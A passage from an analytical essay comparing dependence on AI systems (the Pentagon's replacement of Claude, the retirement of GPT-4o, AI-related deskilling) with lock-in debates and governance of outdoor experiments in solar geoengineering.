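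Replacing Claude itself was much easier than moving the work that people had built around it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that it is simple to take one model out and install another. OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of the formal blacklisting. But the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the tools in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Many contractors first had to find out whether they used Claude, since it could be inside software they had bought from other companies.

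Some estimates of the delay turned out to be too long. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of one contractor warned that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that by 11 September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. Officials had fast-tracked the move, so an organisation with less power over its own rules might well have needed the full 12 months.

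The evidence of harm is anecdotal. One official told reporters that staff had gone back to searching some datasets by hand in Excel, and developers complained of losing agents they had built to sift through data. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, feared that people who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones. The department has published no figures on errors or delays during the change.

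Some staff also put off the work because they expected the dispute to end. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in case the two sides reached a deal before the deadline. This was not unreasonable, since the outcome was uncertain. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Four weeks later an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). People who think a withdrawal may be reversed have less reason to prepare for it, and a long phase-out gives them more time to wait.

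The department depended a good deal on Claude but didn't face a sudden stop, because it could keep using Claude while it built the alternative. If Claude had become unavailable on 27 February, in a sudden stop like the one in June, the migration would still have taken months, and until it was finished staff would have had to do the work by hand or leave it undone.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but users protested and OpenAI restored it within days. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired it as planned.

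OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The share was small partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

GPT-5 was better for most work and was available immediately, so the buffer hardly mattered. But a more capable model was no substitute for users who valued GPT-4o's manner. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protests and found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others relied on it as a companion. Many were angry above all that OpenAI had given them no choice.

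Posts by protesters can't show how common serious distress was, since contented users had less reason to post. Jaime Banks's survey of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, is better evidence, and it found that some of them grieved as if somebody had died. But keeping GPT-4o available carried risks too. Several families sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. A full account of the withdrawal would have to weigh the distress it caused against any harm it prevented, and there are no good figures for either.

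The second attempt may have succeeded because most subscribers had moved to newer models by choice during the six months in between. OpenAI may also have cared less about the protests by then.

### Whether people lose the skill to do without AI

The people who do the work while an AI system is off may have become worse at it. The most cited study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After that, the doctors used the tool for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

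Budzyń and colleagues compared two sets of colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 from the three months before the AI tool was introduced and 648 from the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

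The study was observational, so something other than the AI tool may have caused the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the centres may have changed in other ways. The second period included 1,382 examinations, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more hurried. Even if the tool was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when working without the software, which a warning might fix. The study also didn't follow them long enough to show whether detection would recover once they worked without AI permanently.

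Randomised trials in other fields support part of the worry. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then took it away for the exam. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial with 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Both trials concern people failing to acquire skills rather than experts losing them. But juniors who fail to learn because they rely on AI can't later replace their employer's experts.

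The best evidence in the other direction comes from an outage. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The effect was clearest among those who had used it for a long time.

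The design of the tools probably explains much of the difference. The support workers read good replies all day and chose whether to use them, so they practised the whole task with good examples in front of them. The colonoscopy tool took over noticing, the part of the task that needs the most practice. AI does not necessarily erode skill, but when it does, experience may not protect against the loss.

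Loss of skill also makes the buffer formula too optimistic. Doctors who miss more growths still see the same number of patients, so no backlog builds up, and the harm appears years later as cancers that an earlier examination might have caught. An organisation that wants to know its fallback capacity has to test both how well and how fast people work without AI.

### Which uses have no ready substitute

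AI systems have much shorter buffers than SAI, but customers can often buy a similar model from another provider the same day. A world that had stopped SAI would have few options except restarting it. For ordinary writing, programming and research, having a substitute matters more than the short buffer, which is why the stops so far have been bearable.

Switching to another model is harder for some uses. Classified military systems need a new certificate before anyone can switch, and much medical software needs a regulator's approval. Systems like Maven need to be rebuilt around the new model. A few customers rely on the strongest model for work that weaker ones can't do, as Anthropic's cybersecurity partners did. People attached to a particular model may not accept any other.

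Substitutes are also less reliable when everyone needs them at once. A single customer can switch suppliers quickly, but if a supplier with hundreds of millions of users disappeared, its competitors would need enough spare computers to serve them all, and outsiders don't know whether they have enough. A worse problem arises when one cause disables the main service and its substitutes together, as the Cloudflare fault did in a mild form. A security flaw shared by several models or a government order covering the whole industry could do the same.

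Withdrawals may also have done little harm so far because the systems were new. In nearly all cases, people had used the AI for less than two years, and many still remembered how to work without it. As with SAI, stopping could do more harm the longer people rely on the system, in this case because staff who can work without it retire and employers stop training replacements.

To estimate that harm, researchers would need to know which essential services rely on which models, how much work their staff could do without them, how long switching takes, and what went wrong in past stops. Developers know who sends them requests, and customers know, or could find out, what their staff can still do, but neither has much reason to publish this information. In the June stop, even the list of organisations that got Mythos 5 back early stayed secret.

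Outages can provide some evidence about the effects of withdrawing an AI system without anyone having to withdraw it. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors had come to rely on it. A hospital or benefits office could collect similar evidence by recording how many cases its staff completed, and how many they got wrong, during each outage of its AI system.

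## Detecting lock-in before a technology becomes hard to abandon

An outage reveals dependence on an AI system only after it has formed. People deciding whether to deploy a system would want an earlier warning, while it is still easy to withdraw. Geoengineering scholars have argued about such warnings since the 1990s. Many use the term lock-in, which means that a technology persists because it is hard to abandon rather than because it is the best option.

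Imagine an insurer that handles claims with one AI system and could save £150,000 a year by moving to a better one. The insurer plans three years ahead, so it will switch only if:

yearly saving × 3 years > cost of switching

At first, switching would cost £300,000 and save £450,000, so the insurer would gain from it. But suppose it waits two years, and in that time its staff build dozens of small tools around the old system, raising the cost of switching to £600,000. The insurer now keeps the old system, although the alternative is as good as before.

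### Why research might lead to deployment

Jamieson (1996), in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change*, warned that research on a technology often leads "unreflectively" to its development. One reason he gave was that people in technological societies tend to assume they should do whatever they can do. Another was that research programmes create communities of researchers who promote the technology they study, and officials find it hard to resist them because they are the experts. Jamieson considered this second pattern well documented in medicine. *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that an institution that managed only geoengineering research could survive only if the technology looked viable, and so might oversell it.

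Jamieson still supported the research, without much enthusiasm, because deliberately changing the climate might one day be the lesser evil. He did so on the condition that its ethics be evaluated at every stage, not just at the end. He cited the Human Genome Project, which spent 4–6% of its budget on ethical, legal and social studies.

*Climate geoengineering* (Cairns, 2014) reviews several meanings of lock-in. Technical lock-in comes from the physics, as when stopping stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would cause termination shock. Social lock-in arises when the owners of expensive plant want to keep it running. Cognitive lock-in occurs when experts frame a problem so that one kind of solution looks natural. Of these, only cognitive lock-in could plausibly exist already for a technology that nobody has deployed, and Cairns cites a review of geoengineering assessments in which the framing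 favoured some options over others.

Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, separates lock-in, which is a state, from the processes that can lead to it. Research might slide towards deployment because:

- costs fall, and people want to justify the money already spent
- the idea comes to seem normal and legitimate
- power shifts towards those who favour it
- hype takes over
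- development advances by small steps

None of these is bound to happen, but Tang thinks the future is too uncertain to rule them out. The distinction between the processes and the state is useful for anyone who wants a warning, because the processes should be visible first. Tang also recommends deliberately creating some lock-ins, as a lesser danger than unchecked feedback. This makes the most sense when people lock in a limit on the technology, such as a licensing law that is hard to repeal.

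### McKinnon's case for a built-in way to stop

Supporters often defend geoengineering research as a precaution that would give people a tested option if the world fails to cut emissions. McKinnon (2019), in *Sleepwalking into lock-in?*, asks whether the research might itself be a danger that calls for precaution. She argues that if it is, it can't also count as a precaution against climate change.

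She takes her test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who designed it for cases in which nobody can calculate the odds. People should take precautions, whatever the exact probability, if:

- the possible loss is massive
- they understand the mechanism that would cause it, and the conditions for that mechanism are accumulating

(Shue adds that the precautions must not cost too much. McKinnon thinks this is easily met, since holding back research at such an early stage mostly means forgoing what it might have taught.)

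Climate change passes both parts of the test. For research, the massive loss would be a termination shock, if research led to a long deployment and a war or natural disaster then ended it. The mechanism that leads from research to deployment is lock-in, which McKinnon traces to four feedbacks:

- Economies of scale. A programme is expensive to start, and its continued funding makes it harder for a rival to get going, even one with a better idea.
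- Learning effects. Researchers keep improving the technology they already have, so the case for funding alternatives weakens.
- Adaptive expectations. People get used to whatever exists, and children who grow up under a whitened sky may not miss the blue one.
- Coordination effects. Each country that starts a programme gives the others a reason to speed up theirs, as in the nuclear arms race.

The feedbacks could lock the world into one programme, or into deploying the technology in some form. McKinnon thinks the second kind of lock-in is possible because the only complete test of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is to deploy it worldwide, so a programme that keeps advancing must eventually turn into deployment.

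She leaves open the empirical question of whether the conditions for lock-in are accumulating, though she notes some evidence of cognitive lock-in. She concludes that, while the answer is unknown, somebody must be able to slow or shut down a research programme easily, by withholding money, refusing ethical approval or, for large field tests, agreeing a treaty. She also wants continuous monitoring for signs of lock-in, by somebody with a formal duty to protect people not yet born. She would apply this even to computer modelling, because early choices have the most influence on later ones, but she does not call for a moratorium.

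The weakest step in McKinnon's argument is from lock-in to massive loss. Lock-in makes a long stop less likely because, as Parker and Irvine argue, a world that relied on SAI would want to restart it. McKinnon's disaster therefore also requires a calamity that prevents a restart. She argues that imposing such a risk is wrong even if nothing bad happens, just as drunk driving is wrong even if the driver hits no one. But sober drivers impose some risk too, so the comparison works only if the danger is already substantial, which is the question she left open. Her practical demand for a power to stop is easier to defend than her argument for it, because setting up that power takes little effort at the beginning and would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small.

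### How slippery the slope has been

Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, replies that the case for abandoning research needs two premises: that research will lead to deployment, and that there are decisive moral reasons never to deploy. He doubts both. Against the first, he notes that only about one in nine compounds that drug companies research goes on to development, and that South Africa built a working nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. On the second, he accepts that there are serious moral reasons against SAI, but argues that nobody can yet say they outweigh the reasons in favour in every future, and that finding out would take more research.

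Both of Callies's examples depend on someone having the power to stop the technology. Drug regulators can block a compound, and a government could scrap its own bomb. Callies accepts this, and he complained in 2019 that no regulator was overseeing geoengineering research. His position is closer to McKinnon's than it appears, since he also wants checkpoints at which an independent body can halt a project.

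In *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, Andow (2023) worries that, once a research programme is under way, the people in charge will stop responding to good reasons not to deploy. If there is a credible threat of that, and deployment could be catastrophic, precaution is appropriate even if deployment is unlikely. Andow thinks Callies has refuted only the claim that research makes deployment inevitable, which few sensible people believe. The UN's climate panel reported in 2022 that there was "low agreement" on whether research creates a slippery slope. Andow thinks it should have assessed whether the threat was credible.

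This version of the argument is fairer, but it needs a standard for what counts as "credible". Without one, a critic could object to almost any research, and a supporter could object to stopping research, because a panicked government deploying SAI without understanding it is also a credible threat. Andow doesn't claim to have shown that the threat from research is credible.

Other researchers hold that no well-supported worry justifies restricting early research. They point out that experiments are far smaller than deployment. Harvard's best-known planned experiment would have released about 2 kg of particles per flight, whereas even a first year of deployment might take 200,000 tonnes and cool the planet by only 0.02°C. This difference is a strong reply to the worry that deployment could pass for an experiment. These researchers also say that SAI is no more prone to momentum than other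 technologies, which is less reassuring because Jamieson based his worry on those other technologies.

*‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (Bellamy and Healey, 2018) reports on a one-day workshop in London where 16 experts imagined the next twenty years for four climate technologies. The experts foresaw so many obstacles that Bellamy and Healey recommend encouraging research instead of constraining it. But two of the four technologies remove carbon dioxide, which is much more expensive than reflecting sunlight, and only two small groups considered stratospheric aerosol injection. The exercise is evidence of what some well-informed people expected in the late 2010s, not of what will happen.

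The historical record is better evidence. Two decades after Crutzen's essay, protests and official caution have stopped several of the most prominent outdoor experiments, and nobody is close to deployment. This refutes the claim that research inevitably leads to deployment. It is weaker evidence against the claim that research creates momentum towards deployment, because many of the protesters acted on their belief in the slippery slope, and a warning can be correct even if heeding it prevents the outcome. Budgets were also tiny, so the feedbacks McKinnon describes had little chance to develop. This may be changing. Around 2020, supporters of research could still say that no company was working on SAI, but in October 2025 the start-up Stardust announced that it had raised $60 million.

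A slide toward deployment can happen faster in AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November, and three years later it released ChatGPT, which ran on a far more capable model. OpenAI said before the November release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so by Andow's standard it might have been responding to reasons rather than sliding. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart, which is a good reason to write down in advance what evidence would stop a release.

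### Moral hazard

Research could also do harm without ever leading to deployment, because people who expect SAI to cool the planet might try less hard to cut emissions. In this debate, "moral hazard" refers to the worry that a stopgap will weaken efforts on the underlying problem.

Experiments on the public have mostly failed to find the effect. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, surveyed 2,509 Americans, some of whom first read a balanced description of SAI. Reading it did not significantly change their support for policies to cut emissions, and it made them less confident that technology would solve global warming without such cuts. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tracked the behaviour of 2,284 Americans, including donations to climate charities and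 clicks on petitions, and also found no significant effect. Wording can change the result, however. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a study in which solar geoengineering did displace other climate action in people's minds when the researchers called it a "great solution" that needed little else.

*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* found no evidence of moral hazard in games where groups decide how much to spend on cutting emissions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) then varied how well solar geoengineering worked in such games. Having it available generally made players cooperate more on cutting emissions, but they cut less as it became more effective and more certain. This is worrying because nobody would want to deploy a version that worked badly.

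As SRM360 points out, individual attitudes are a poor guide to governments and companies. For them, moral hazard may simply be good accounting. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, examines the economic models that governments use to compare climate policies. Cutting emissions slowly is cheaper than cutting them fast, partly because power stations can run to the end of their working lives. So when modellers add solar geoengineering as an option, the cheapest path involves higher emissions. In one such model, from 2018, the peak amount of carbon in the air rises by 70 billion tonnes, equivalent to 257 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 45% of what people emit stays in the air, the extra emissions are:

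257 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 570 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide

Clark rounds this to 600 billion tonnes, about 15 years of emissions at today's rate.

Nearly everyone in the field says that solar geoengineering must not delay emissions cuts, but Clark shows that they may mean different things by "delay". An economist may mean emitting more than the cheapest overall plan allows, in which case the extra 600 billion tonnes don't count as delay. Most other people probably mean emitting more than would be right if the technology didn't exist. By that standard, the models justify a large delay.

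The same ambiguity could arise in a hospital that uses AI to cover a shortage of radiologists and then trains fewer of them. Its accountants could call the cut efficient, and they would be right if the AI never failed. But the prospect of AI doesn't always lead to such cuts. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals kept training them, and Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

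### What the comparison with opioids hides

Supporters of solar geoengineering sometimes compare it to a painkiller. Someone with a bad back should have physiotherapy, but that takes time, and a painkiller can relieve the pain in the meantime. Clark finds this a strange comparison, given that opioid overdoses killed more than 81,000 Americans in 2023. She also thinks it wrongly focuses on a patient weighing relief against risk, and leaves out the companies that profited from the drug and the officials who let them.

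In 1998, Purdue Pharma sent more than 15,000 doctors a video about a construction worker whose painkillers had let him return to the work that caused his pain. Clark sees the same reasoning in the economic models, where solar geoengineering allows people to keep emitting.

Clark thinks the idea of addiction does apply in one respect. Addiction harms people partly through withdrawal, but also because they rearrange their lives around the supply. If one generation used SAI so that it could emit more, later ones would have to keep the flights going while they removed the extra carbon dioxide. Removing 30 billion tonnes a year from the air by machine could take about 300 exajoules of energy, more than half of what the world uses today. The comparison is still imperfect, because an addict gets both the relief and the withdrawal, while in Clark's scenario they fall to different generations.

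Talk of addiction to AI can mislead in the same way. The word fits some users of companion chatbots, though even there it draws attention to the user's weakness and away from the company that designed the product. It fits a benefits office badly, because nobody there craves the AI. A manager bought it to save money, a supplier made it convenient, and the claimants who would suffer if it stopped had no say. Treating the office's dependence as a problem of self-control would miss the decisions that people could have made differently.

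### Four indicators for AI

McKinnon's feedbacks apply to AI with small changes, and an organisation or regulator could check an indicator of each one. No single indicator proves lock-in, because a worrying result can have an innocent explanation.

| Feedback | Indicator | Innocent explanation for a bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Time and money needed to move a real task to another supplier | The task needs a special certificate whoever supplies it |
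| Learning effects | Number of people who have done the task without AI in the past year | There is less demand for the task |
| Adaptive expectations | Targets that staff can't meet without AI | The old targets were too easy |
| Coordination effects | Decisions to deploy faster, or with fewer safeguards, that cite a rival | The rival is an excuse for something the developer wanted anyway |

The time needed to switch AI models varies widely. The website company Cosmic moved its agents to another model during the stop in June 2026, while the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude. Many customers never find out how long they would need. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, only 11% of the teams building products on AI models had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. The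 survey doesn't show whether teams stayed because they were satisfied or because leaving was hard, but a team could find out how hard leaving would be by running a trial migration.

The evidence is mixed on whether organisations are losing the staff they would need to work without AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025, from American payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. These workers would normally become the next experienced staff. In the same year the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Some employers have also gone back to hiring people. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it started recruiting people again because quality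 had suffered, which was easy because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

Expectations can change faster than staffing. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, told employees that using AI was a basic expectation, and that teams asking for more staff must first show why AI couldn't do the work. Under a rule like that, departments plan every later budget, along with their headcount and deadlines, around AI. Working without it then looks like a failure to meet the target, even if nobody has lost any skill. The protests over GPT-4o show that users can also come to expect access to a particular model within little more than a year of its release.

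Competition is the easiest of the four feedbacks to see in written records, and the one a single customer can do least about. Sundar Pichai, Google's head, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise much. Governments reason similarly. In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

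### Locked in to AI, but not to one model

AI is further along than anything in geoengineering on all four counts. It has customers, the equivalent of a fleet, and workers who have forgotten how to manage without it, while SAI has none of these. Some organisations have come to depend on AI without knowing it, such as the military contractors who had to search their own software for Claude.

In one respect, AI is less prone to lock-in than SAI. Two SAI programmes in the stratosphere would interfere with each other, whereas dozens of AI models compete for the same work. Many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. A shared standard for connecting models to other software, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google adopted in 2025, lets customers keep many of those connections when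 they switch. Open-weight models give customers another way to leave a supplier. But suppliers are also finding new ways to keep people. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so anyone who leaves has to start again with an assistant that lacks that history.

McKinnon's distinction between a particular programme and the technology in general also applies to AI. Competition weakens lock-in to any one model, but it probably strengthens lock-in to AI as a whole, because it lowers prices, spreads use and makes each developer afraid to slow down. For example, an insurer that can quickly switch AI suppliers may still be unable to process claims without AI.

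An organisation therefore needs to know the cost of switching to another model and the cost of giving up models altogether. It also needs to set a limit on each in advance, because a limit chosen later will tend to rise with the cost. The insurer could have set its limit for switching at £450,000, the point at which switching would stop paying for itself, and checked the cost against it at every contract renewal. That would have given it a reason to act in the first two years, when it could still afford to leave.

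## Approving trials outside the laboratory

Limiting switching costs helps organisations that already use a technology. People can refuse it earlier, when someone proposes a trial outside the laboratory. Some of the fiercest disputes in solar geoengineering have been about such trials, though most were tiny. None of the three best-known trials would have released enough material to affect the climate, but all three were abandoned, for reasons that had little to do with physical danger.

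### Three cancelled experiments

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) began in 2010 with £1.6 million of public money. Most of the project was desk and laboratory work, but the engineers also wanted to pump water up a hose held by a balloon at a height of 1 km. According to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*, they planned to pump 100 kg an hour and watch how the balloon behaved in the wind. A full-scale version might carry sulphur up a 20 km pipe.

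The research councils funding SPICE put a stage gate in front of the balloon test. This is a checkpoint at which an independent panel must be satisfied before a project gets money or permission for its next step. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from a civil society group. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, describe five criteria, which come to roughly this:

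- the test is safe and the team is managing its risks
- it complies with the regulations
- the team has explained the project clearly to the public
- the team has thought about how people might later use the technology, and with what effects
- the team has consulted the public and other interested groups

SPICE never passed the gate. According to a statement published by the Science Media Centre, the lack of sufficient public consultation was reason enough to postpone the test. The project leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it in 2012. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* gives his two reasons: there was no international agreement on how to govern such research, and two team members had applied for a patent on the hose system before the project started. They had told the funders, but some of their colleagues learned of it only a year or so into the project. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial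 cancelled* notes that nobody accused the two of acting improperly. But none of the gate's five criteria covered financial interests, so the review was poorly suited to identifying the patent application as a problem.

Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment), first proposed in 2014, would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon in the stratosphere. The aim was to see how the particles spread and changed the chemistry of the air. Talati (2025) writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that a typical plane flight emits more material. In 2019 Harvard appointed an independent committee, which included Talati, to advise on whether the experiment should proceed. The committee looked at safety, scientific merit, finances, legal compliance and public engagement.

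In 2021 the researchers planned to fly the balloon platform from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, demanded that they cancel. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public, and warned that the technology itself could be catastrophic. According to The Arctic Institute, the committee had said it would engage with people at the appropriate time. It then advised against the flight, and Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* reports that the team had suspended work by August 2023. The team ended the experiment in March 2024 because of technical problems and the difficulties over engagement.

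The third team kept its plan quiet to limit protests. In spring 2024, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed a mist of sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to see how the particles spread, as a step towards brightening clouds at sea. They believed they needed no permits, and they sprayed on six days, for less than three minutes at a time. *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment* (Begert, 2024) reports that the mayor found out from a newspaper.

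The city, as the museum's landlord, halted the spraying in May, saying it breached the lease. The city's experts found "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*, and its staff drew up conditions for continuing, such as air monitors. The council still voted unanimously in June to end the experiment. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists concerns including the lack of notice, the failure to approach the air and water regulators, and how close the spraying was to the public. One councillor objected that approving the test afterwards would reward the researchers for not disclosing it.

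The researchers replied that they had not designed the test to alter clouds. This was true, but they did not mention the follow-up trial that the programme was considering. E&E News' *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* later revealed that this trial would have covered 3,900 square miles of ocean, an area larger than Puerto Rico.

After the Swedish flight, one of SCoPEx's lead investigators said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Judging by Alameda, secrecy seems no safer, although this record would not include a secret test that nobody discovered. Secrecy in Alameda also gave the council a grievance it could act on regardless of what its experts found.

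### Why one committee per experiment works badly

The SCoPEx committee left a detailed framework for reviewing experiments, but advises others against repeating its arrangement. It concluded that governing a single experiment is "extremely challenging" and makes sense only where no standardised, centralised system exists. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues call for common rules to be in place before anyone proposes a test, in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024).

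Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the SCoPEx advisory committee for part of its life, describes the committee's problems in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, published on Legal Planet. The researchers had been planning for several years before the committee existed, so it had no influence on their early choices. It looked to outsiders like an afterthought, or a way to justify the project. Its members had to invent their own procedures, and they and the researchers never fully agreed on who should run the public engagement, which did not take place. Sikina Jinnah, a co-chair, wants a public body with enforcement powers to take over the work of such committees, according to UC Santa Cruz.

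This is only one committee's experience, and nobody has yet tried the system its members prefer. But the timing problem is probably general, because a reviewer who arrives after the team has chosen the design, site and date can only approve the plan or block it.

### From principles to approval criteria

Researchers have had general principles to follow since 2009, when a group of British academics drew up the Oxford Principles for a parliamentary committee:

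- regulate geoengineering as a public good
- let the public take part in decisions
- disclose research and publish the results openly
- have independent experts assess the impacts
- settle the governance before any deployment

Nearly every later assessment repeats the Oxford Principles. A 2010 conference at Asilomar, California, added that independent experts should keep reassessing the research as it advances. The lawyer Anna-Maria Hubert's 2017 code of conduct also covers monitoring and moral hazard. In 2018 the ethicists Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière objected that the Oxford Principles contained too little about justice, respect and legitimacy. Their own Tollgate Principles would require officials to notify and consult the people affected before making any decision.

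These texts vary in how useful they are as approval criteria. It is much harder to check whether a team is treating the technology as a public good than whether it has published its plans, and reasonable people could disagree about whether SPICE's patent met that standard. The principles also don't specify how much consultation is enough or who may refuse. SCoPEx had independent review and disclosed far more than most research does, yet it still met opposition over a flight that would have released no material. SPICE's stage gate was more practical because it turned broad aims into five requirements and named the people who had to be satisfied before the project received the money.

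### The ARIA programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to learn from these failures. Its £56.8 million programme funds 22 projects, five of which involve outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* requires the effects of any experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. A team first looks for possible sites, then consults residents, while independent experts publish environmental and legal assessments. An oversight committee makes a recommendation, and ARIA's chief executive decides. ARIA publishes the recommendation and the decision before the experiment starts. The teams must also publish their data and let other researchers use their patents free of charge, which addresses part of SPICE's problem.

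Only one project has run an outdoor experiment with ARIA's money. Since January 2026 it has been pumping seawater onto winter sea ice in Nunavut, in northern Canada. The water freezes and thickens the ice, which might then last longer into the summer and keep reflecting sunlight. The team has finished its first year of testing, starting with 0.1 square kilometres, and may expand to one square kilometre if the local communities agree. Symes, who directs the ARIA programme, wrote in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (April 2026) that the programme's most important scientific findings were still to come.

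The two letters about this project differ slightly on Inuit consent. ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval, but asked ARIA to try its best to get consent from two bodies that represent Inuit nationally and internationally, and to consider postponing if they didn't give it. The chief executive, Ilan Gur, replied nine days later in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). He was satisfied that the two host communities had consented, and he approved the funding. But he told his staff only to try their best to consult the larger bodies before the start, and to build consent "over time". The committee could not overrule him, but anyone can compare the letters and ask him to explain the difference.

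ARIA has not yet had to apply its procedure to a really hard case. The Nunavut project continued earlier fieldwork in places where the researchers already knew people, and it puts nothing into the air. A British team hopes to charge a patch of fog with electricity in the winter of 2027, and another won't spray seawater outdoors before 2028. Neither had a confirmed site by August 2026. The procedure will get a more serious test when one of these teams asks a British town to accept an experiment nearby.

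### Whether a small physical risk is enough

Some supporters of research think that reviewers should consider only an experiment's safety and scientific quality. SilverLining, a non-profit that later helped to pay for the Alameda test, took this position in its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*, which it sent to the SCoPEx committee. It argued that the public should debate whether to fund or use the technology, but that non-scientists should have no influence over individual small studies. Researchers in other fields already run similar outdoor trials with little opposition. Talati mentions a team that put thousands of litres of lime-enriched seawater into a Florida estuary to test a way of removing carbon dioxide. If physical risk were the only concern, it would be inconsistent to allow that trial and refuse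 SCoPEx's release of 2 kg of chalk.

Others reply that people are objecting to what the experiment could lead to. ARIA's Oversight Committee accepted that the ice tests were small, but noted that one of the organisations running them has a mission to "prove and scale" its methods, and concluded that this wider context "cannot be ignored". In a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, Pierrehumbert and Mann went further, arguing that small trials can't answer the important questions about global deployment and may develop a technology that somebody less careful will use.

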